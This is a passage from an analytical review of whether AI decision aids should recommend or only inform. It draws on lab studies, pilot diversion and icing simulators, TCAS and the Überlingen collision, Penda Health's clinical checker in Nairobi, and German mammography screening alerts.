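The last group tested Miller's proposal most directly, because its members decided when to view the evidence for and against by clicking two buttons. It had the worst average score, though the differences in accuracy between the five groups could be due to chance. The differences in time were more reliable, and this group took about ten seconds longer than people given only a recommendation, without any measurable benefit.

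Only 63% of the people given evidence on request opened both sets in every round. When Kornowicz asked people how they had made their estimates, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one of the person's characteristics, compared with 55% of those with evidence on request. He suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the AI. If so, withholding the recommendation did not prevent this.

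Model accuracy may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Le and colleagues used a model that was right half the time, whereas Kornowicz's was right 75% of the time. In the house-price study, the advantage of withholding the prediction would disappear at almost exactly 75% accuracy. This match may be a coincidence, since the tasks and measures differ, but it makes the two results look less contradictory.

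How much the display added also depended on the task. With three possible prices, people who saw evidence for all of them learned something that an explanation of one prediction would have left out. When the only possibilities are above or below the median, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so showing both sides adds little to an ordinary explanation.

In the house-price study, people saw the evidence from the start and had three worked examples and 12 houses to learn how to read it. Kornowicz's participants had to request the evidence and made only four estimates, with no feedback until the end. His display was probably easier to understand, because he added written descriptions after a pretest showed that people struggled with bar charts alone. But scores based on four estimates are noisy, and his varied considerably more within groups than those in the house-price study,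 so he could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one Le and colleagues found.

### Tests with a language model and with trauma doctors

Exploring the evidence without a recommendation added more time in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026). The study gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. It used outputs from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and the AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

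What did differ was how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes the person accepts, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones has a threshold of about 0.5. Someone who accepts 69% and 31% has a threshold of about 0. Both are equally good at telling real themes from false ones, but the second person makes almost twice as many false accusations, which would matter a great deal if the task were identifying criminal suspects.

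Compared with no AI, a bare recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. This supports Miller's view that recommendations change how people judge, even when average accuracy stays the same. Evidence alone may also change how people judge, because the margin of error for its effect includes a drop as large as the one from a bare recommendation. A lower threshold isn't always worse, since participants were very cautious to begin with and probably missed many real themes.

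Clinicians under time pressure gained more from a recommendation than from information alone. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians trained in treating severe injuries. The clinicians listened to reports on 12 simulated patients and had 30 seconds after each report to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a simulated AI system displayed the important findings during the report. In others, it also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

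The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no AI, and 1.26 times as high with information alone, though the second increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of aid could also be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that information alone is useless. Neither aid slowed the clinicians down, and they ran out of time in eight of 816 decisions.

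The wrong recommendations did surprisingly little damage. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave the same wrong answer in 34, but in 26 of these they had already chosen that answer. Late recommendations to experts may be less harmful than early recommendations to novices. The late timing also makes it harder to credit the recommendations with all of the improvement. Among final answers that clinicians chose before any recommendation appeared, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone, although the display was the same in both up to that point.

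The information display also differed from Miller's proposal, because it summarised the patient's condition without arguing for or against a treatment. Yin and colleagues cite work by Ermellino and colleagues (2024) that is closer to the proposal, in which a language model generates the arguments on each side in conversation. People can't add up these arguments as they can add weights of evidence, but they may still infer an answer from which side is longer or better written.

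### Aids that ask questions

An aid could offer no evidence and only ask questions. For example, it might ask the cabinet what they would expect to see if the neighbour's fleet were only on exercise. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions from language models, cites earlier research which found that questions designed to make people reason can help them recognise flawed claims. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes tutoring systems that use questions to lead students through a problem, including SocratiQ, which adapts its questions to each learner. But these systems are meant to help students learn, so their approach may not suit a cabinet that has to decide on a response within twelve hours.

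An experiment on planning meals for diabetes, in *Engaging with AI* (2025), comes closer to decision support. It compared six additions to an AI's suggestions, one of which was AI-generated questions, with only 18 people in each group. All 108 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then received the addition. Because everyone saw a recommendation first, the experiment can't show how people would do with questions alone.

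An aid's questions can also imply advice. If it asks about fuel reserves only when its calculations are unfavorable to a naval escort, officials will soon learn to treat the question as a warning. To avoid this, designers could have the aid ask the same questions about every option, but officials would then spend time on many irrelevant questions.

A better argument for questions and unlabelled evidence may be that they preserve skill that people could lose by relying on recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in which people learned from AI explanations that left out the answer but not from recommendations they saw after deciding. Recommendations don't always prevent learning, though. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024)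 tested an aid that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains how the AI's choice differs. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own more than ordinary explanations did, with no loss of accuracy. A recommending aid that addresses people's likely mistakes might therefore protect their skill better than a non-recommending aid whose evidence they don't open.

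## Aircraft: choosing a diversion airport and avoiding a collision

Few of the experiments described so far set a tight deadline, so a slow aid did little more than make people wait. Pilots have less time, because the aircraft burns fuel and other traffic keeps moving while they think. A crew that can't reach its destination usually has minutes to pick another airport, and a crew on a collision course has less than a minute to decide whether to climb or descend. For diversions, researchers are still comparing aids that inform with aids that recommend. Engineers moved collision-avoidance systems from informing crews to instructing them and, on some aircraft, to flying the manoeuvre automatically.

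### Recommendations or hints

When a technical fault, a sick passenger or bad weather keeps a flight from its destination, the pilots must decide where else to land. These *diversions* are rare. The 32 professional pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a median of 2,500 flying hours but had made only one or two diversions.

Each pilot sat alone at an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside it. The tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots had only this information and could open it only when something went wrong. Another eight received recommendations once the emergency began. The system sorted the airports by score, marked no more than three, and coloured an entry yellow if the airport barely met a criterion or red if it failed.

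Eight more pilots received hints from the start of the flight. Their table had yellow and red marks but no ranking, and the marks changed to suit the emergency. For example, a crosswind of 16 knots may matter little in normal flight but can be critical after an engine failure. The remaining eight had hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The scores came from a formula the researchers had tuned by hand, not from machine learning, but the formula combined so many criteria that pilots could hardly tell why one airport scored higher than another.

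All the pilots flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva, and the system favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system favoured Casablanca, the nearest airport. In the third, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the flight was due to land there, and the system favoured Hanover. This last recommendation was a trap, because many other flights to Hamburg would also head for Hanover and the system did not account for traffic.

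| What pilots had | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 seconds (p = 0.066) | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 99 seconds (p = 0.025) | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 119 seconds (p = 0.006) | 3 of 8 |

After the engine failure, pilots with any of the aids decided faster than pilots without AI, although the evidence is weaker for recommendations alone. The estimates are imprecise. Hints could have saved anywhere from 10 to 188 seconds, and the three aids did not differ reliably from one another. Zhang and colleagues had expected pilots to decide more slowly with hints than with recommendations, but they found no sign of this.

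In the medical emergency, pilots with both aids decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Pilots without AI were about as fast as those with either aid alone, because under this much pressure they tended to check only the nearest airports, which is quick without help. When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and the aids made no measurable difference to how long pilots took.

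### How preparation saved time

Even on a normal flight, pilots keep considering where they would land if something went wrong. The hints helped them do this. Some pilots had already chosen an airport for a very urgent case, so when the passenger fell ill they only had to confirm that the plan still made sense. Those with both aids then saw a recommendation that matched their plan, and took it as confirmation. Pilots with recommendations alone saw the same airport at the top of the list, but they were less prepared and had to spend time checking it.

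The researchers timed each decision from the moment the pilot opened the tablet, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot named an airport. They didn't count the time pilots spent studying the table beforehand. This is the right measure for the speed test, since pilots have to decide after the emergency begins, but the hints may have moved work earlier without reducing it. The pilots with hints also had the table earlier than the others, so the study can't separate the benefit of the coloured marks from the benefit of having the table in advance.

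Preparation was much less useful after an interruption. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine before they began choosing an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves. When Hamburg airport closed, their preparation did not fit the situation, because they had mostly planned for emergencies that required a quick landing and now needed an airport that would suit passengers bound for Hamburg.

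The choice of airport could also matter more than the speed of the decision. In the medical emergency, 14 pilots said they would generally prefer to land at Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. A pilot who took 82 seconds longer to decide but chose Casablanca would still land well before one who chose Faro.

The cabinet in the strait dispute could prepare similarly by working out during quiet weeks how it would respond to a blockade. This would probably be less reliable than a flight crew's preparation for a passenger's heart attack, because a rival has good reason to look for a move that nobody has planned for.

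### Why so many pilots chose Hanover

The researchers had told the pilots that the aid considered only what appeared in the table. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers answered, as air traffic control would have, that Hanover was running out of capacity. The number of errors therefore shows how many pilots failed to consider a factor that the aid left out.

In the group with recommendations, only two pilots thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who had put the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. This fits the idea that people reason differently when they start from a proposed answer, although the numbers are tiny.

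The hints contained no proposed answer, yet half of the pilots who had them made the same mistake, perhaps because of the red marks. Runways at several airports, including Berlin, were slightly wet, which the pilots considered harmless. Pilots without AI mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. The hints showed them in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore. One said the red had made them look at Hanover, even though they knew the Berlin runway was fine. So a designer who chooses the threshold for a red mark also influences which airport looks best.

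Each group had only eight pilots, so a single pilot changes a group's error rate by 12.5 percentage points. The increase from one error to six with recommendations is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the increases with hints (p = 0.14) and with both aids (p = 0.28) could easily be due to chance. The most important comparison for restricted aids is between hints, with four errors, and recommendations, with six. By the same test, a difference at least that large in favour of hints would occur by chance in about three of every ten experiments. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that recommendations caused over-reliance in this scenario, but very little evidence that hints caused less of it.

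When Hamburg closed, the pilots who had only the plain table made the fewest errors and took no longer than the others. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit of the system was a quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several places. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful, while all of them accepted the hints in principle. Some suggested that the system show its recommendation only after they had decided.

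Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should find the hardest step in a decision and support that step. They consider evaluative AI a special case of this approach. For diversions, the hardest step is gathering information. The pilots in their study did this alone, but airliners normally carry two pilots, who share the work and can catch each other's mistakes.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

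In the diversion study, the aid's recommendations and the hints differed in both content and timing. An older experiment on aircraft icing more directly compares telling pilots what is wrong with telling them what to do.

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail and cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a planned system that would detect the effects of ice and help the crew respond. The system could use a *status display*, which shows where the ice is and leaves the response to the pilots, or a *command display*, which recommends the response. A mistake about the location can be dangerous because lowering the nose, the normal response to a wing stall, can make a tail stall worse.

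For *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder asked 27 commercial pilots to fly 20 landing approaches each in a simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display, and nine had neither. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tail ice, and four had no ice. The information on the displays was right 70% of the time.

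Both displays improved performance when they were right, but when they were wrong, performance was worse than with no aid. Bragg and colleagues give stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures combine the two displays, so they don't show how much worse a wrong command was than a wrong status report.

They do suggest that an aid with this level of reliability was worse than no aid. If r is the share of cases in which the aid is right, and the stall rates stay the same, the overall rate is

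18r + 89(1 − r).

At r = 0.7 this is about 39%, compared with 30% for unaided pilots. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for aided pilots to do as well as unaided ones. The real figure might be higher, because pilots would probably trust a more reliable aid more and so do worse when it was wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, suggest that commands may be better when pilots have to respond immediately, even if some of the commands are wrong. They favour a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when there is more time. But a stall during a landing approach is both urgent and dangerous, so their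 advice doesn't settle which display to use in the case that the experiment tested.

A status display also comes close to giving advice. A pilot who knows both kinds of stall and learns that the ice is on the tail mostly knows what to do. But the pilot still has to work out the action from the diagnosis, and may notice while doing so that the movement of the controls doesn't match the display. This could be why wrong status information did less harm than wrong commands, but that can't be confirmed from the experiment.

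### From traffic warnings to commands

Two airliners flying toward each other, each at 450 knots, get a quarter of a nautical mile closer every second. A pilot who first sees the other aircraft five nautical miles away has 20 seconds to avoid a collision. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how it works in the booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*.

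TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and, where available, their altitude. It then estimates how much time is left:

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed.

For the two airliners above, a distance of 12 nautical miles leaves 48 seconds.

The system gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* only informs the crew about the other aircraft, so that they can look for it and prepare to act. Under international rules, pilots are not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. A *resolution advisory* gives the crew a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb or descent, or restricts the manoeuvres they may make. The FAA describes these as recommended manoeuvres, but in practice pilots have to treat them as commands.

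Both approaches are still in use. The United States requires at least TCAS I, which gives only traffic advisories, on turbine-powered passenger aircraft with 11 to 30 seats. Larger airliners must carry TCAS II, which gives both kinds of alert. Crews can also switch TCAS II to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, which effectively turns it into a restricted aid. The FAA wants crews to minimise their use of this mode in flight (*Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2024).

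According to the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, a traffic advisory begins between 15 and 48 seconds before the closest approach, with longer warnings at higher altitudes. A resolution advisory begins between 15 and 35 seconds before that point. The system's calculations assume that pilots start the first manoeuvre within five seconds, and respond within two and a half seconds if the command later becomes stronger or changes direction.

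A rough calculation shows why these limits are so tight. A typical command calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the warning comes T seconds before the closest approach and the pilot takes D seconds to react, the aircraft can move about

25 × (T − D) feet

in the remaining time, ignoring the few seconds it needs to reach that rate. With 35 seconds of warning and a five-second reaction, this is 750 feet. If the pilot spends 20 seconds interpreting a display, it is 375 feet. With 15 seconds of warning, even a five-second reaction leaves only 250 feet.

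Early FAA analysis found that 90% of resolution advisories required a vertical movement of less than 300 feet. At 1,500 feet per minute, moving 300 feet takes 12 seconds, so a pilot with 35 seconds of warning could in principle spend 23 seconds thinking, and a pilot with 15 seconds could spend three. The real margins vary because both aircraft may manoeuvre and the required separation depends on altitude, but pilots have little or no time to study a display and compare options.

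Commands also coordinate the two crews, which better information for each crew would not do. Two crews who both understood the situation perfectly might still both descend. When both aircraft have TCAS II, their systems exchange messages and select complementary manoeuvres, so that one climbs while the other descends. A controller could arrange this by radio given several minutes, but in 20 seconds the crews' separate judgements are unlikely to be a safe substitute.

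The FAA's safety studies estimate that, with TCAS, near mid-air collisions are less than a tenth as common as they would be without it. The system can also cause some, for instance if the other aircraft reports the wrong altitude or makes a manoeuvre that defeats the command. It also depends on the pilot responding as expected. Crews have very little time to recognise the rare command that is wrong, so the case for following the commands rests on their overall record.

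### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the final minute. Both crews received traffic advisories at 21:34:42, 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. At 21:34:56, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend.

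The BFU transcript shows that the Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict between the TCAS instruction and the controller's. One member said, "It says 'climb'", and another said, "He is guiding us down." They kept descending, and the Boeing's crew, following TCAS, also descended. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board both aircraft died.

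Either plan would probably have worked alone. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the aircraft would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart. They would also have separated if the Tupolev had followed its TCAS command to climb. Instead, the Tupolev descended on the controller's instruction and the Boeing descended on its TCAS command. TCAS operates independently of air traffic control, and the controller didn't know what commands it had issued.

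Faulty rules contributed to the accident, which is sometimes used as an easy example of humans wrongly overruling a machine. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes the investigators' concern that international rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, which had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, was the most widely criticised party and accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

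More information about the other aircraft might not have saved the Tupolev's crew, because their immediate problem was not knowing which of two contradictory instructions took priority. A clear rule could have settled that before the flight. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now explicitly tells pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to return to their assigned altitude once the risk of collision has passed. Like the diversion plans that pilots made in normal flight, such a rule saves time in an emergency because part of the decision has already been made.

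It also shifts real authority from people to the system. The FAA's 2024 guidance says that collision avoidance systems don't reduce the flight crew's authority or responsibility. But earlier FAA guidance, quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, warns that a crew that doesn't respond to a resolution advisory effectively takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft safely apart. The crew therefore keeps formal authority but has strong reasons not to overrule the system.

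Airlines can measure how closely their pilots comply, using recorded flight data and guidance such as IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot with TCAS Advisories Using FDM* (2022). In an airliner cockpit, a departure from the system's command needs an explanation, whereas government officials who always followed an AI adviser would raise concerns about rubber-stamping.

### Letting the autopilot respond

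Even a command that needs little interpretation can lead to mistakes when pilots have only seconds to respond. The TCAS command "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" required pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but the FAA reports that they occasionally did the opposite. Version 7.1 of TCAS II replaced the command with "Level Off, Level Off", which states the required action more clearly.

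The same update gave TCAS more scope to reverse its commands during an encounter. This was a response to the Überlingen collision and a near-collision in Japan in 2001. In both cases, pilots had manoeuvred against the command, and the system needed to work better when that happened.

Another approach is to automate the response. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research programme, reports that pilots do not often respond in exactly the way TCAS is designed for, which reduces its safety benefit and can disrupt air traffic control. It proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot on all aircraft with TCAS, extending a system that Airbus had already developed. The autopilot would then fly the manoeuvre, but pilots could still disconnect it and take over.

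This is not yet general practice. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, lists the Airbus connection as an additional capability. Under IATA's standard instructions, pilots disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory themselves. On aircraft with the connection, however, TCAS, which began by informing pilots and later gave them commands, now also executes the manoeuvre.

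An automatic response largely fails the control test, because the outcome depends on the pilot's judgement only if the pilot intervenes within seconds. It is reasonable to accept this in collision avoidance because everyone involved wants the aircraft to miss each other, the system controls only a brief vertical manoeuvre, and the crew resumes the planned flight afterwards. A cabinet choosing between a protest and a naval escort has to weigh objectives its members may disagree on, so the success of TCAS does little to justify automating that choice.

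### When information alone is no longer enough

None of these studies varied the available time while keeping the task the same, so they can't establish an exact limit. For a simple choice that two crews have to coordinate, about half a minute is a reasonable estimate. TCAS starts by giving only information, at most 48 seconds before the closest approach, and starts giving commands at most 35 seconds before it. Engineers chose this timing based on what pilots and aircraft can do, so it is useful evidence, but it was not an experimental test of slower alternatives.

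A choice among several options needs more time. After the simulated engine failure, pilots without AI must have taken at least about two minutes on average, since pilots with both aids were 119 seconds faster. Information alone was enough for that decision. It would probably not have been enough if the pilots had been unprepared and had only half a minute to decide.

Preparation can lower the limit. The trauma clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' study rarely needed more than the 30 seconds they had, probably because many had formed a view while listening to the report on the patient. An aid that only informs may therefore work when people have between about half a minute and two minutes to decide, if they already understand the situation and know what they would do in the likely cases.

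When pilots have less than half a minute to act, commands have a clear advantage only if they are reliable enough. The icing aid, which was wrong 30% of the time, appears to have caused more stalls than it prevented, and its wrong commands did more harm than its wrong status reports. If designers can't make commands reliable, a status display or no aid at all may be safer.

These times apply to trained crews making narrow decisions. The limit would be much longer for a cabinet, or for the military planners whose decisions can take hours, because they have more evidence to absorb and more people to consult. Twelve hours could be plenty for a cabinet that has already studied its options, but too little for one that still has to identify them.

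## Medical checkers that speak only after the clinician has decided

Some pilots in the diversion study wanted the system to show its recommendation only after they had chosen an airport. Two medical systems work roughly this way. The clinician records a judgement, and the software compares it with its own assessment and interrupts with an alert only if the two differ. This can be called the *human-first order*.

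Having the clinician decide first should protect independent judgement because the software can then change the outcome only where it raises an alert. A recommendation that comes before the decision can influence every case, including those the clinician would have got right alone. When the software misses a problem, the clinician's own decision stands, as it would have without the aid. A false alarm can still do harm, but by then the clinician has examined the case and has reasons to weigh against the alert.

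This protection takes time because the person has to do the whole task, then read any alert and perhaps revise the decision. A human-first checker is therefore useful only to people who could have met the deadline without it. If the cabinet in the strait dispute needs four days to write a plan and has twelve hours, a machine that checks finished plans would not help.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review an officer's notes during the visit. An early version gave feedback only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Since January 2025 the check has run automatically whenever an officer fills in and leaves one of five fields (main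 complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications).

| Response | Meaning | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Nothing, but can open the comment |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | Read and acknowledge it, then change the decision or leave it |

Penda first tried checking only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Moving the check earlier solved this, but officers now work ahead of the checker only within each step. An officer writes the patient's history before seeing any comment on it, but that comment arrives before the diagnosis and may influence it.

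*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda randomly assigned officers to the groups within each clinic. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

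After an introductory month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This amounts to one diagnostic error avoided in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. Together these figures imply the underlying error rates:

diagnosis: (1/18.1) / 0.160 ≈ 35% without the tool, 29% with it

treatment: (1/13.9) / 0.127 ≈ 57% without the tool, 49% with it.

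Even with the tool, the panel saw a treatment error in about half of the visits. The ratings are fairly noisy, since two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The physicians judged the visits from written notes, which were longer in the AI group, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

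Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of other patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had answers from only about 39% of patients.

The median consultation took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Officers therefore spent about 47 extra minutes (3.4 minutes × 13.9 visits) for each treatment error they avoided, though the same minutes also helped them avoid other errors. Visits with few AI responses took about as long in both groups, and the difference grew with the number of responses, which suggests that officers spent the extra time dealing with the feedback. The extra time is manageable in a clinic with a short queue, but less so in a crowded one.

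### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

During the first month, many officers did not act on the alerts. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was red. The software also ran for officers without the tool, logging alerts without showing them, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. At the start the rate was 35–40% in both groups.

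Some of the causes were technical. Responses slowed when many officers used the system at once, until Penda's engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. During testing, red alerts about missing history had appeared so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. Officers had also waited to see whether an alert would appear, until the designers added a green tick.

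Penda also appointed respected colleagues as champions, coached officers individually, and sent each officer their own "left in red" rate and their rank among their peers. The AI group's rate fell to about 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could be chance, to 13% afterwards.

This campaign complicates the control test because the "left in red" rate includes well-founded refusals as well as careless ones. The physicians found a meaningful diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last check on the diagnosis was red. Officers who rejected the alert in the other 54% may have been right, but their ranking would still have suffered. Like pilots who receive a TCAS command, officers could refuse but knew that their refusals were counted.

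A green response was not a reliable sign of good care either. The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green, and an officer who read green as approval would have missed them.

### A later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the same tool in Penda's clinics from April to July 2025, this time without extra incentives to use it. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

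Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. This difference could still be due to chance, because the estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

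The quality of recorded decisions did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis rose by about the same factor. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, with a slight shift towards longer visits in the AI group. A checker therefore need not add as much time as it did in the earlier study, although the added time may have shrunk partly because clinicians were not pushed to heed alerts.

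Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28%. This looks much more like relying too little on the advice than accepting it uncritically. But the totals combine good and bad advice, so they do not show how officers responded to the 42 bad alerts, which matter most for the control test.

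A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have missed an infant's heart problem, which a specialist later confirmed. If such cases are rare, a trial of this size could easily fail to detect their effect on patients as a whole.

### When an alert is also a recommendation

AI Consult recommends actions as well as checking decisions. The model's instructions require it to give a colour, a reason for the colour and an action for the officer to consider, and OpenAI describes the tool as providing "LLM-written recommendations". In one visit, an officer prescribed metronidazole, an antimicrobial drug, to a toddler with diarrhoea. The red alert stated that the drug was not indicated because the tests had found no protozoal infection, and recommended stopping it. The officer removed the drug. Green responses could also contain advice. For a teenager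 with a throat infection, one endorsed the diagnosis and suggested penicillin or amoxicillin.

The alerts therefore make AI Consult a recommending aid, even though the officer writes something first. The difference between checking and recommending, which can also affect how the law treats clinical software, is clearest when there are many possible answers. For a two-year-old with vomiting, the tool flagged that a blood test showed anaemia and that the diagnosis did not mention it. That alone would have been a check, leaving the officer to work out the cause and treatment, but the tool also suggested possible causes and further tests.

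Penda could make the tool close to a verification-only aid by keeping the reasons and deleting the recommended actions. This would have changed little in the metronidazole case, since "not indicated" practically means "stop". Both studies compared the whole tool with no tool, so they cannot show whether the reasons alone would have prevented as many errors.

### The safety net in German breast screening

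In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently examine each woman's X-ray images. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied what happened when radiologists could use AI software from the company Vara. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023.

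The software's *safety net* operates only after the radiologist has read the images without its help. If the radiologist considers them unsuspicious but the AI rates them highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. The table shows what happened to the alerts in the group where at least one radiologist used the software.

| Stage | Women | Share of the previous row |
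|---|---|---|
| Screened with AI support | 260,739 | – |
| AI rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist saw an alert after an unsuspicious reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Recalled for further tests | 541 | 50% |
| Diagnosed with breast cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than they accepted, so they were not following the software automatically. Some of the rejections may have been wrong, because some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have had cancers that nobody found at the time. Eisemann and colleagues left this question to follow-up two to three years later.

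This alert is close to a recommendation because, with only two possible answers, an objection to "unsuspicious" can only mean "suspicious". However, the radiologist who accepts it does not make the final decision. Half of the accepted alerts led to no recall, which suggests that the consensus conference filtered out many false alarms.

Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used AI as an additional reader after two radiologists and sent the cases it flagged to arbitration. This meant that a radiologist who may have missed a cancer was not the only judge of the alert. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found no consistent effect of AI on recalls across six studies. The effect seemed to depend on the alert threshold and on how programmes settled disagreements, not on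 the algorithm.

### Eleven alerts for each cancer

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when the problem it looks for is rare. Of the 2,233 alerts that radiologists saw, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis and 2,029 did not. The number of alerts they had to examine for each cancer was therefore

1 + 2,029/204 ≈ 11.

Those 2,029 alerts affected only 0.8% of the women screened, but cancers diagnosed after an alert were about a tenth as common, at 0.08%. If such cancers were half as common and the other alerts stayed the same, there would be about 21 alerts per cancer (1 + 2,029/102). Radiologists who are better at finding cancers themselves must therefore examine more alerts for each cancer they missed.

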